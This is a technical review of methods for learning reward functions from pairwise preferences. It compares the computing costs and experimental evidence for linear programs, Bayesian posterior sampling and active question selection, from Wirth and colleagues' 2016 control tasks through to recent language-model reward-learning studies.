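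Elliptical slice sampling usually needs several likelihood evaluations, because it tries one angle after another until a proposal passes the threshold. In tests by Murray and colleagues, slice samplers evaluated the likelihood much more often than the alternatives. The researchers estimated that tuning could make their method about twice as fast, but thought that having nothing to tune was worth the extra time.

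The number of angles the sampler tries depends on how much of the ellipse is acceptable. Suppose the person makes no mistakes and the n = 40 feature differences are all at right angles to each other. The acceptable part is then a single arc with an average length of 360°/(n + 1), or about 9°, and the sampler tries about eight angles before it hits the arc. A simple implementation would need about 45 billion multiplications.

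Most of this repetition is avoidable. Every proposal has the form w cos θ + ν sin θ, so its preference differences are

d = (w · x) cos θ + (ν · x) sin θ

The sampler already has w · x from the previous update. Once it has computed ν · x for every comparison, each further angle takes 80 multiplications instead of 28,000, so the total stays close to 5.6 billion.

When n is smaller than D, sampling the n preference differences instead of the D weights takes even less computation. Under the prior, these differences have a joint Gaussian distribution. According to Murray and colleagues, drawing from an N-dimensional Gaussian takes about N² operations, after a one-time setup of about N³. Here that is 1,600 operations per sample, or 320 million in total. The mean weight vector can then be computed from the mean differences by solving one small system of linear equations.

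A narrow arc also makes each sample less informative, because even the weights that no answer constrains change slowly. In the right-angle example, a rough calculation suggests that 100,000 samples give about as much information on an untested weight as 140 independent draws. *Adaptive Generalized Elliptical Slice Sampling* (2026) proves that N samples are as informative as N independent ones when the posterior equals a Gaussian prior with the same spread in every direction, and that the chain slows down substantially when the posterior differs from the prior. More informative answers therefore tend to require more samples.

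If the answers contain no mistakes, the sampler can calculate the acceptable part of the ellipse and draw from it directly, instead of searching for an angle. *Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints* (2019) describes this version, which takes about nD operations per sample and never rejects a proposal. The acceptable part can consist of several arcs, and *A Fast, Robust Elliptical Slice Sampling Implementation* (2024) gives a method for finding them in time proportional to m log m for m constraints, with large speed-ups in high dimensions.

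Preferences are an easier case because each answer allows exactly half of the ellipse, and every half includes the current w, so together they leave a single arc. In the running example with w = (0.4, 1) and ν = (1, −0.5), this arc runs from −34° to 5°. The method needs a starting vector that fits every answer, which a linear feasibility program can supply. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) uses this kind of sampler for people who never contradict themselves. Its example uses 60,000 samples to infer someone's preferred room temperature from 19 comparisons.

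### What the alternatives cost

The 2016 linear program has 2n constraints, each involving all D weights, so one pass over them takes about 2nD multiplications, or 56,000 with 700 features and 40 comparisons. A solver makes many passes over the program's 740 variables, but even a thousand passes would take only 1% as many multiplications as sampling. One gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss also takes about 2nD multiplications.

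According to Benavoli and Azzimonti, the computation a Gaussian process requires grows with the cube of the number of data points, and the memory grows with the square. In models that assign a utility to each item, the data points are the compared items, and n comparisons involve at most 2n of them. A Gaussian over D weights has a covariance matrix with D² entries, and each new comparison takes about D² operations.

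The table gives the leading term of each computing cost for the 2016 case and for a larger one. The larger case has dimensions that might arise when training only the last layer of a language-model reward model.

| Method | Leading cost | D = 700, n = 40 | D = 4,096, n = 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slice sampling, 200,000 samples | 200,000 × nD | 5.6 billion | 82 trillion |
| Linear program, one pass | 2nD | 56,000 | 820 million |
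| Bradley-Terry, one gradient step | 2nD | 56,000 | 820 million |
| Gaussian over the weights, all n updates | nD² | 20 million | 1.7 trillion |
| Gaussian process, one matrix inversion | (2n)³ | 512,000 | 8,000 trillion |

The Gaussian process is among the methods that need the least computation in the small case, but it needs by far the most in the large one. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that standard approximations, which summarise the data with a small set of representative inputs called inducing points, make its computation proportional to the number of data points.

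The methods also differ in how much memory they need. With 700 features, a point estimate takes 700 numbers, a Gaussian's covariance matrix takes 490,000, and 100,000 stored samples take 70 million.

### Measured run times

Wirth and colleagues solved every linear program in less than 0.1 seconds with Gurobi, a commercial solver. Sampling took 80 to 90 seconds in the gridworld, their smallest task, and 100 to 150 seconds in the others. The system re-estimates w after each answer, so 40 iterations of the largest task would take 67 to 100 minutes of sampling, compared with at most four seconds of linear programming. Wirth and colleagues expected that tuning could reduce the number of samples but that a substantial gap would remain.

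Much of the gap probably comes from the implementation. By the end of a run, the gridworld had 25 features and about 25 comparisons, so 200,000 likelihood evaluations would take about 125 million multiplications. That is about 45 times fewer than in the largest task, yet sampling took more than half as long as it did there. Most of the time must have gone into overhead that depends little on n or D, such as starting each update and calling the likelihood function, and that faster code could reduce.

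Arithmetic also accounts for little of the run time in a later system, Bayesian REX, which learns rewards for Atari games. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used it to draw 100,000 samples from 66 preferences in about five minutes on a laptop, without using the graphics processor. Bayesian REX trains a neural network to produce 64 features, freezes it, and adds up the features of each trajectory once. For each proposed w, it then only has to multiply these stored totals by the weights. The 66 preferences are all the possible pairs among 12 trajectories, so scoring the trajectories takes only about 77 million multiplications for the whole chain.

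The stored totals are essential because, without them, every proposal would require running the network again on every step of every trajectory. Bayesian inference from demonstrations takes even more computation, because computing the likelihood of a proposed reward requires finding the best behaviour under it. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single sample would take more than 10 hours of training on a graphics processor. Sampling from comparisons is slow compared with linear programming, but it takes far less computation than this older Bayesian method.

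The methods also take up the time of the person making the comparisons. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that extends the 2016 work, notes that researchers usually consider a person's time more expensive than a computer's. Two minutes of sampling could be worthwhile if it saved the person a few questions. The more important measure is therefore how much each method's behaviour improves with a given number of comparisons.

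### The design of the 2016 test

Wirth and colleagues put each way of estimating w into the same learning loop:

1. Estimate w from all the preferences so far.
2. Improve the policy for the resulting reward, while limiting how far it can move from the previous policy.
3. Run the new policy to collect 10 trajectories.
4. Compare the new trajectory that has the highest estimated utility with the best one so far, and keep the winner.

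Each iteration added one preference between randomly chosen trajectories, except the first, which added two. A program stood in for the person and always chose the trajectory with the higher true total reward. The learner had no access to these rewards.

The test compared three estimates of w: the solution of the linear program, the posterior mean, and the sample with the highest likelihood. Wirth and colleagues tuned the limit on policy changes by hand.

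| Task | Features | Steps per trajectory | Iterations | Trials | Best estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gridworld | 25 | 300 | 25 | 20 | linear program |
| Bicycle balancing | 400 | 50 | 25 | 20 | posterior mean, with the linear program close behind |
| Pendulum swing-up | 700 | 60 | 40 | 20 | most likely sample |
| Acrobot | 300 | up to 500 | 15 | 10 | only the linear program was run |

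### Results in the four tasks

The gridworld has 5 × 5 cells with different rewards, and the chosen action succeeds only half the time. It is easy to navigate, but many cells have similar rewards, which makes the true reward function hard to reconstruct. The linear program did best here, and Wirth and colleagues based their argument for exact solutions on this result. Their system also outperformed *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour and colleagues, 2014), an earlier Bayesian method designed to explore uncertain parts of the utility function.

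That argument depends on why the Bayesian estimates did worse. The chain may have been too short, which a longer run or a better sampler would fix, or the posterior itself may have favoured less useful weights. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss exactly would have been a useful control, since it also avoids sampling but uses a different objective from the linear program's.

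In the second task, the system keeps a bicycle upright by shifting the rider's weight and turning the handlebars. The posterior mean and the linear program performed almost equally well, though the mean was slightly better according to the paper's conclusion. Wirth and colleagues took this as a sign that complex Bayesian methods are probably unnecessary for this task. In the dissertation, about five comparisons were usually enough to learn the task, so it does little to distinguish between methods.

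The pendulum task was harder. The linear program was the fastest to reach a total reward of about −1,900, where all three methods stopped improving for a while. The most likely sample was then the quickest to improve further, and the linear program finished ahead of the posterior mean.

Exploration may explain this order. The dissertation notes that a pendulum can't reach some states until the policy is good, so early comparisons provide no information about them. A learner that uses the posterior mean ignores untested features, while the most likely sample and the linear program can give them large weights and so lead the learner to try something new. Wirth and colleagues didn't test this explanation, for example by setting the most likely sample's weights on untested features to zero.

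An acrobot is a pair of linked rods with a motor only at the joint between them, and the task is to swing the tip above a certain height. A random policy rarely succeeds within 500 steps, so most early trajectories are equally bad. Wirth and colleagues therefore made sure every run produced a preference within the first three iterations. With the linear program, the median policy took 211 steps after 15 iterations, compared with 385 for an earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz. According to the dissertation, some of that improvement may come from the new system's more flexible policy.

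There was no time to run the Bayesian estimates on the acrobot, so the linear program's good result on that task is no evidence about which formulation is better.

Each estimate performed best on one of the three tasks where they were compared. The paper reports medians and quartiles over 20 runs but no significance tests, so the small differences may be due to chance. The linear program never did badly, which is a good reason to try it first, but three tasks are too few to conclude that it is generally as good as the Bayesian estimates.

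### Why the test was easy on the linear program

Because the simulated person made no mistakes, the preferences never conflicted. The gridworld had one feature for each cell, so the true rewards fit every answer. This assumes the system added up the features without discounting later steps, which is standard for such methods according to the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues. In the other tasks, features far outnumbered comparisons, so a perfect fit almost always existed.

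Minimising the 0-1 loss is easy under these conditions. The main difficulty the Bayesian formulation was supposed to handle is deciding which answers to give up when they conflict, and this hardly arose. The test also didn't show how well the linear program's double penalty works with contradictory answers. The paper reports the rewards the policies earned but not how many preferences each w satisfied, so it's unclear whether the linear program missed perfect fits, as it does in the running example.

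A more basic limitation is that the system never used the spread of the posterior. It reduced 100,000 samples to one w, chose the next trajectory to compare by its estimated utility, and controlled exploration with a fixed limit on policy changes. The Bayesian versions therefore spent computation on the uncertainty and then discarded it. The experiment compares three point estimates, so it can't show whether knowing the uncertainty is useful. Wirth and colleagues left it to future work to link exploration to the confidence of the utility estimate.

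The time saved by the linear program also mattered less than the ratio of run times suggests. The three tasks with continuous states and actions used a Gaussian process for the policy, which is separate from the utility function, and fitting this policy took most of the computing time. Wirth later reported 1 to 30 minutes per iteration for a similar system. In a 30-minute iteration, removing 150 seconds of sampling saves only 8%. At 150 seconds per iteration, sampling for ten acrobot runs would have taken about six hours, so policy fitting was probably the larger obstacle there too. The gridworld didn't use a Gaussian process, so sampling probably took a much larger share of its time.

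### The later version with noisy preferences

In a dissertation, Wirth changed the Bayesian method in ways that address some of these problems. The new version drops the 0-1 term from the likelihood and keeps only the sigmoid, which allows for mistakes on close comparisons. It also uses the posterior's spread to choose comparisons and encourage exploration. Wirth fixed the prior width and the steepness in advance instead of tuning them for each task, increased the number of trials to 30, and ran this version on the acrobot as well. But the dissertation doesn't repeat the comparison with the linear program, so the gap in the 2016 results remains.

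In one of the noise tests, Wirth added Gaussian noise to the pendulum's rewards before generating the preferences. The method worked well with small amounts of noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 20, the method needed substantially more comparisons but still learned the task.

This noise was mild compared with the total rewards, which range between −4,000 and −1,000 in the charts. Even if Wirth added the noise independently at each of 60 steps, its standard deviation would be only about 155 for a trajectory's total and about 220 for the difference between two trajectories. Such noise mostly reverses preferences between trajectories of similar quality, and these mistakes are also the most probable ones under a sigmoid likelihood.

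A second test used the bicycle task and a noise model from *Programming by Feedback*, in which the chance of a wrong answer depends on the difference in true reward. The new method beat the older one at the median and upper quartile, but its lower quartile showed convergence problems. Wirth suggests that its trajectories were more alike than the older method's, which would have made wrong answers more frequent. The comparison is uncertain because the older results came from only ten trials.

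### A test on human chess annotations

The same dissertation contains a more informative test of how human mistakes affect a linear program. Chess players often annotate recorded games with symbols that rate a position, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. Wirth turned pairs of rated positions from the same game into preferences and used them to learn the weights of a chess program's evaluation function. This function assigns a utility to each position, using 16 features in the simpler of two versions. Wirth then tested the learned weights in tournaments against the original program.

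The annotations were noisy, at least when judged by the program's original hand-tuned evaluation. Annotators and the evaluation agreed on only 61% to 69% of preferences between positions with neighbouring ratings, and on 83% of preferences between positions at opposite ends of the scale. This supports the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that people make more mistakes on close calls, although some of the disagreement may come from errors in the program's evaluation.

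Wirth fitted the 16 weights once with a hinge loss and once with a sigmoid loss. The hinge loss had no penalty on the length of w, so the fit was a linear program that Gurobi could solve to high precision. Over 200 games per pairing, the weights from the sigmoid loss played substantially better, but both versions remained weaker than the original game-playing program.

When Wirth removed every preference that contradicted the original evaluation, both losses recovered that evaluation, even from a random 10% of the remaining data. The choice of loss therefore made a large difference only when the answers were noisy, so the noise-free design of the 2016 test looks like a serious limitation. The parallel isn't exact, because the hinge loss, unlike the 2016 linear program, stops rewarding wider margins, and because the chess data had far more comparisons than features.

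In the chess test, Wirth optimised both losses directly, so each produced a single weight vector. The advantage came from a better model of human error, which doesn't require sampling, so the result also isn't evidence that a posterior is better than a point estimate.

In an earlier chess experiment with a ranking support vector machine, a large data set still left one weight poorly determined. After normalisation, the learned weight for the difference in material (the value of the pieces each side has left) was only 13% of its hand-tuned value. Experts mostly annotate interesting positions, which rarely have a large imbalance in material. Wirth created more lopsided examples by removing a piece from the losing side of positions that were already lost. This raised the weight to 34% and improved the program's play. More preferences of the original kind would probably not have helped, because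 using all of them instead of half had barely changed the weights.

In the dissertation, these preferences number in the millions, so sampling takes substantial computation. With 16 features and one million comparisons, 200,000 likelihood evaluations take 3.2 trillion multiplications, while one gradient step on a convex loss takes 32 million.

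## Whether uncertainty reduces the number of comparisons needed

The main practical argument for a posterior is that it might reduce the number of questions, since people's time costs more than computing. In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, Viappiani (2020) notes that every question takes the user time and mental effort, so a system should ask few questions and pick the most valuable ones. Bıyık makes the same argument for robots. A posterior can help by showing which weights are still uncertain after the answers so far.

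Sampling also takes up the person's time if they have to wait for it. The 2016 sampler took around two minutes after each answer, so 20 carefully chosen questions would take someone at least 40 minutes. Bıyık therefore also developed methods that choose several questions at once.

The argument could be wrong if a method that returns a single weight vector can find equally good questions by other means, or if choosing which questions to ask does not help much.

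### What an answer is worth

In the running example, suppose the person makes no mistakes. Two answers leave a cone of 37.9° for the direction of w. If the next pair of trajectories differs only in feature 1, the person prefers the one with more of it with probability 70%. Entropy measures how unpredictable such an answer is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For p = 0.7 this is 0.88 bits. A better question offers one more unit of feature 1 in exchange for 0.134 units of feature 2. This splits the cone in half, so the answer gives 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. A question about feature 2 alone gives no information, because every w in the cone gives the same answer.

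Six more even splits would narrow the cone to less than 1°. A comparison with a random direction cuts the cone only 21% of the time, and less often as the cone narrows. On average, n random comparisons leave a cone of 360°/(n + 1), so narrowing it to 1° takes about 360 comparisons.

This comparison is too favourable to active querying, because real answers contain mistakes. With noise, the information gain of a question is

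I = H(average of p_w) − average of H(p_w)

where p_w is the probability that a person with weights w prefers the first trajectory, and both averages are over the posterior. The first term is the total unpredictability of the answer. The second is the part that would remain even if the system knew w. If two trajectories are nearly identical, the answer is a coin flip under every w, both terms are 1, and the gain is zero.

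In the example, if the next answer follows the Bradley-Terry model and the prior has σ = 1, noise reduces the information from the even-split question to only about 0.01 bits, because the two utilities are close under every plausible w. If the trajectories differ ten times as much in both features, the question yields about 0.4 bits. A question is therefore informative only if the plausible weight vectors disagree strongly on it.

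Noise also limits how much active querying can achieve. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison adds at most ¼xxᵀ to the matrix H of the Laplace approximation, where x is the feature difference. If the features are bounded, the standard deviations after n comparisons can't shrink faster than 1/√n, whichever questions the system asks. Good questions can still reduce the number of comparisons needed by a large factor, but they can't keep halving the uncertainty with each one.

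### Expected utility of selection

Information gain treats everything about w as equally worth knowing. A system that only wants to find good behaviour can use the expected utility of selection instead, which is the expected utility of whichever option the person picks:

EUS(A, B) = P(A preferred) × E[U(A) | A preferred] + P(B preferred) × E[U(B) | B preferred]

If the person makes no mistakes, this is the average over the posterior of the larger of the two utilities.

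The two measures can rank questions differently. Suppose the system will carry out one of the two trajectories it asks about, and again σ = 1 and there are no mistakes. The answer raises the expected utility of the chosen trajectory by 0.04 for a pair that differs by one unit of feature 1, and by 0.10 for the even-split question. But if the first pair differs by three units of feature 1, the gain is 0.11. The answer still carries only 0.88 bits, but the gain is larger because the wrong choice would lose three times as much utility.

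A system usually has more than two options, and after an answer it can choose any of them. The value of information of a question takes this into account:

VOI = Σ P(answer) × max E[U(τ) | answer] − max E[U(τ)]

The sum is over the possible answers, and each maximum is over all available trajectories τ. Evaluating a single question therefore requires finding the best trajectory after each possible answer. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) reports that optimising this quantity usually takes too much computation.

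If the person makes no mistakes, the pair with the highest expected utility of selection also has the highest value of information, so the system can choose a question without computing the value of information. With Bradley-Terry noise, this holds approximately. The result covers choosing one question at a time, not planning several ahead.

*Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that, with 506 options, finding the best question took two weeks by value of information and two days by expected utility of selection. The paper's fastest method took 0.05 seconds. It starts with any pair of options and works out which option would be best after each possible answer. Those options form the next pair, and the method repeats this until the pair stops changing. It can stop at a pair that isn't the best, but in simulations it usually led to the best option within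 a few questions.

### APRIL and its two support vector machines

Averaging over the version space is hard when there are many features. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced the average with two point estimates. APRIL compares each new trajectory with the best one so far. To evaluate a candidate, it does the following:

1. Add the preference "candidate over current best" to the data and fit a ranking SVM. Call the result w⁺ and the minimised objective F⁺.
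2. Add the opposite preference instead and fit another. Call the results w⁻ and F⁻.
3. Compute the score (w⁺ · ψ_candidate)/F⁺ + (w⁻ · ψ_best)/F⁻.

Each SVM solution is a proxy for the average weight vector on one side of the split. The inverse of its objective value is a proxy for the probability of that side, because a larger region allows a wider margin and therefore a smaller objective value.

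In the running example, one question is about feature 1 alone. With APRIL's setting of C = 100, the SVM returns (1, 4) with an objective of 8.5 if the person prefers more of feature 1, and (−1, 6) with an objective of 18.5 if the person prefers less. The inverses of these objectives, rescaled to add up to 1, are 69% and 31%, almost the same as the posterior's 70% and 30%.

That is partly luck. For the even-split question, the same calculation gives 29% and 71%. SVM margins are in units of utility, and the feature difference in the first comparison is more than four times as long as the one in the second. This makes the side of the cone next to the first constraint seem larger than it is. If all the feature differences had the same length, the estimate would be exactly 50%.

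Akrour and colleagues first tested the score on an artificial problem. They drew a random true weight vector and 1,000 random candidates in 10, 20, 50 or 100 dimensions, and averaged the results over 101 runs. For the benchmark, they estimated the expected utility of selection from 10,000 weight vectors sampled from the version space. The two-SVM approximation came close to the benchmark and got worse only gradually as the number of dimensions grew. The benchmark also became less accurate in high dimensions, since the number of samples stayed the same.

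This is good evidence that a system can choose questions without sampling a posterior. But picking candidates at random also caught up as the number of dimensions grew. With 100 unknown weights and few answers, almost any comparison gives new information, so choosing carefully helps less.

They then ran APRIL on two control tasks:

- In a simulated cancer treatment, the system sets a drug dose every month for 12 months. The simulated expert prefers the treatment with the lower sum of final tumour size and toxicity.
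- In the mountain-car task, the expert prefers the run that reaches the top sooner or gets closer to it.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert demonstration, found the best policy by the second iteration in the cancer task and after seven iterations on average in the car task. APRIL matched it after about 15 iterations in both tasks, with one answer per iteration and no demonstration. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, never matched inverse reinforcement learning in either task.

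These results show that about 15 answers can be enough, but they don't show whether that was due to how APRIL chose its questions, because Akrour and colleagues didn't test random questions on these tasks. The method also takes a fair amount of computation. In the cancer task, they averaged each candidate policy's score over 11 trajectories, which required 22 SVM fits per policy.

### Querying with linear constraints alone

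Viappiani and Boutilier's 2011 paper also describes a way to choose questions without probabilities. The system represents the version space with linear constraints. A trajectory's maximum regret is the most utility the person could lose by getting it instead of an alternative, under any weight vector in the version space. The system recommends the trajectory with the smallest maximum regret, and asks the question whose worst possible answer leaves that smallest value as low as possible.

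The result about recommendations and questions also holds here, so a pair of options that minimises the maximum regret when the person may pick either one is also an optimal question.

In the running example with w₂ = 1, the version space is the range of w₁ from −0.2 to 0.5. A simple rule would be to cut this range in half by asking whether w₁ is above 0.15. The Bayesian method splits the posterior probability evenly at 0.134, so the two questions are practically the same.

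As with other hard constraints, one wrong answer permanently rules out the true w. With a noise model, a wrong answer only makes the true w less probable under the posterior, and later answers can correct this.

### Random exploration in control tasks

Wirth and colleagues concluded from their 2016 experiments that complex directed exploration might be unnecessary. They thought random exploration was enough if the system could control the balance between trying new behaviour and using what it had learned. Their system controlled this balance by limiting policy changes, which kept the trajectories varied.

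There is a practical reason to prefer this in reinforcement learning, where a system can only offer comparisons of behaviour it can produce. To find the trajectory that would give the most informative comparison, it needs a model of the environment or many trials, and Wirth and colleagues wanted to avoid using a model. Their tasks also had up to 700 features, and APRIL's artificial test suggests that random choices do relatively well in such high dimensions.

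The evidence for this conclusion is weak, though. The 2016 system beat the Bayesian method *Programming by Feedback* in the gridworld, but the two also learned utilities and policies differently. A fair test would have changed only how the 2016 system chose comparisons. That system's comparisons also weren't entirely random, since it picked the new trajectory with the highest estimated utility.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) ran a more direct test in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their system selects pairs to ask about from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories, so it doesn't have to generate informative ones. They represented uncertainty with either an ensemble of reward networks or dropout, and chose pairs by either information gain or disagreement. Disagreement is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of networks that prefer the first trajectory.

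Many standard tasks were useless for this purpose, because a policy trained with a constant reward did about as well as one trained with the true reward. The table gives results for the five tasks where the reward mattered. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained with the true reward gets 100.

| Task | Random questions | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
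| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| Running robot | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement worked better than choosing them at random in four of the five tasks. When dropout was used to estimate uncertainty, the chosen questions were usually worse than random ones. The formulas were the same in both cases, so the benefit depends heavily on how good the uncertainty estimate is. Each result used only three random seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

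Disagreement's success is a little surprising. If half the networks give the first trajectory a 51% chance and the other half give it 49%, disagreement is at its maximum, but the information gain is only 0.0003 bits. The simulated person in these tests always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward, so the answers were reliable even when the two rewards were close. That may have favoured disagreement. With real people, disagreement could waste questions on near-ties.

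Other robotics results are also mixed. In the mini-golf study, the Gaussian process beat the linear model only with chosen questions, whereas PreferenceEKF didn't do significantly better with chosen questions than with random ones.

### Active Preference Optimization

Language models make it easier to choose questions, because a developer can sample many responses to a prompt with little compute and show people only the most informative pair. Active Preference Optimization (APO), a method by Das and colleagues, chooses the prompt as well. It asks about the pair with the largest u(x), the standard deviation of the utility difference under a Gaussian posterior. In practice they use an unweighted H, to which each comparison adds xxᵀ. This multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + u(x)², so picking the largest u(x) increases the determinant as much as one comparison can. Statisticians call a set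 of experiments that maximises this determinant D-optimal. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that several recent papers adapt this idea to preference collection.

Since the unweighted H doesn't depend on the answers, a developer with fixed features could choose all the questions before collecting any answers, then fit a point estimate to the results. So this kind of active querying needs a D × D matrix but not a full posterior.

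The drawback is that APO doesn't detect when earlier answers have already settled a question. In the running example, the unweighted standard deviation is 0.24 for w₁ and 0.82 for w₂, so APO selects a question about one unit of feature 2 over a question about one unit of feature 1. But if the person makes no mistakes, the sign of w₂ is already known, and so is the answer about feature 2. APO selects that question because the size of w₂ is still uncertain.

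Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, all but one of N prompts test the same direction of w. A learner that samples far fewer than N prompts will probably miss the remaining one, and the weights it infers from the others lead it to choose the wrong response there. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce the loss on that prompt while their number stays far below N. With APO, the worst loss over all prompts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T comparisons, if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the features and weights are bounded.

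The proof concerns the loss on the worst prompt, which makes the problem look larger than it would be for most users. In the construction, the loss on the missed prompt is log(N − 1). With 1,000 prompts, this loss is 6.9, but the average over all prompts is 0.007. The result matters if the rare prompt is important, for example if it concerns safety.

In the first of two tests of APO, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the preferences instead of a person. A reward model trained on the 5% of 5,000 comparisons selected by APO was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A language model trained on rewards learned from the 10% of comparisons selected by APO won 60% of the time against one trained on rewards learned from a random 40%.

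The second test used the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma on a public set of dialogues, with a larger reward model as the judge. APO again won 60% of the time. But Das and colleagues had raised the share of near-ties in the training set to 56%, from about 43% in the source data, to highlight the importance of choosing prompts carefully. APO tends to avoid near-ties if similar responses have similar features, so its advantage may be smaller on ordinary data.

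### Thompson sampling for a small language model

Cercola and colleagues use the last-layer Laplace approximation to choose which pairs of responses to compare. Their method draws a reward function from the posterior and takes the response with the highest reward. It then picks a second response using a score that favours strong responses and those whose probability of winning is most uncertain. A parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to strength.

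The test used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another reward model in place of human raters. The control compared pairs of randomly sampled responses. After 1,400 comparisons, the learned reward model correctly predicted 56.1% of held-out preferences with random pairs and 57.7% to 59.7% with chosen pairs, depending on α. In a separate experiment, after 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 54.9% with random pairs and 58.7% to 63.5% with chosen pairs.

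The paper describes the best results as relative improvements of 6% and 14%, which are gains of 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points. The first result averages three runs and the second comes from a single run. Random pairs did slightly worse in the larger experiment than in the smaller one, which suggests that these numbers are very noisy. Every value of α beat random pairs in both experiments, which is more convincing than the size of the best gains.

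It is less clear that using uncertainty caused the gain. In the larger experiment, the best setting was α = 1, which ignores uncertainty when choosing the second response, and the smallest gain came from α = 0, which relies on it most. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration becomes less useful once the reward model is accurate enough. However, α = 1 isn't a pure point-estimate method, because the first response still came from a posterior sample. A control that picks two strong responses using only the point estimate would have shown how much the posterior added.

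### Google DeepMind's large-scale test

The largest reported savings come from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, one comparison per prompt, and measured how often its responses beat those of the original model. They compared four systems:

- The offline system collects all comparisons on responses from the original model, then trains a reward model, then trains the language model.
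- The periodic system repeats this process every 25,600 comparisons, each time with responses from the latest language model.
- The online system updates both models after every 64 comparisons. It samples 16 responses to each prompt and asks about a random two.
- The uncertainty-guided system works like the online one, but asks about the two responses whose comparison is most uncertain.

The last system measures uncertainty by adding 100 small networks, or heads, to the reward model. Each head is the sum of a network that stays at its random starting values and one that is trained on the comparisons. The fixed parts differ from head to head, so the heads tend to disagree where the trained parts haven't learned from the data to compensate. For every pair among the 16 responses, the system uses each head to compute the probability that the first response wins, then picks the pair for which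 this probability varies most across the heads.

If the heads differ only a little, the information gain is roughly proportional to this variance divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average probability, so the two criteria often agree. Unlike Shin and colleagues' disagreement measure, the variance is close to zero when every head assigns a pair a probability near one half.

In one example, the task is to say whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because a preference between them would reveal almost nothing about content. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

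The uncertainty-guided system matched the offline system with fewer than 20,000 comparisons, compared with the offline system's 200,000. The 100 heads added less than 5% to the number of parameters, so estimating uncertainty required little extra computation in this case. This weakens the objection that Bayesian methods require too much computation, although the heads approximate a posterior much more crudely than the 2016 Markov chain does.

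The tenfold saving isn't all due to uncertainty. The offline system learns only from the original model's responses, while the uncertainty-guided one keeps getting comparisons of its own improving responses. The online system has this advantage too, even though it uses a point estimate. It also depends on a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues added to the training signal for every response. This prevented the decline that earlier online methods showed after a while.

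Only the difference between the online and uncertainty-guided systems measures the effect of using uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues plot both systems and conclude that online learning and uncertainty each produce very large gains, but they give the tenfold reduction in comparisons only for the two combined. The uncertainty-guided system also has a larger reward head, though they report that a larger head didn't help the other systems. They also report that earlier work on active querying for language models reduced the number of comparisons by a factor of two to five.

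This experiment used simulated human raters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored each response, and the simulator drew its answers from these scores using the Bradley-Terry model. The reward models being trained assume exactly this kind of noise, so the test leaves out tired raters and mistakes that follow another pattern. The same simulator also judged the final responses, so if it has quirks that people don't share, a system that learns them faster gets a better score.

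Asghari and colleagues also predict that with a million comparisons, their method would match the offline system with a billion, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rate after n comparisons with the curve

win rate = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b)

with separate values of a and b for each system. For the prediction to hold, the offline curve has to remain accurate at 5,000 times as many comparisons as the experiment had prompts. The formula also assumes that both systems eventually win every time. If the offline system levels off earlier, no number of comparisons would let it catch up, and the saving would have no finite value.

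## Whether uncertainty changes which behaviour should be chosen

A full posterior is less clearly useful once the last answer is in and the system has to choose what to do. A system that only maximises expected utility needs just the posterior mean. It makes the same choice whether the posterior around that mean is narrow or very wide, so any computation used to estimate the spread was wasted.

### Why the mean can be enough

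Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when rewards are inferred from demonstrations, the best policy for the posterior's average reward also has the highest expected value over the posterior. A policy's value is a sum of state rewards, weighted by how often and how soon the policy visits each state. These weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. Every policy's average value over the posterior therefore equals its value under the average reward, so the same policy maximises both.

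Ramachandran and Amir had no simple formula for the posterior mean and used a Markov chain to estimate it, so their theorem doesn't save any sampling. But a network can sometimes learn a posterior mean directly. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. A network that minimises squared error learns the average reward given the behaviour, which is the posterior mean. They prove that the result approaches the Bayes-optimal answer as the data grow, provided people behave the same way in training and in use. The method never computes a distribution over rewards, but it needs many tasks with known rewards, which a system that learns from one person's comparisons doesn't have.

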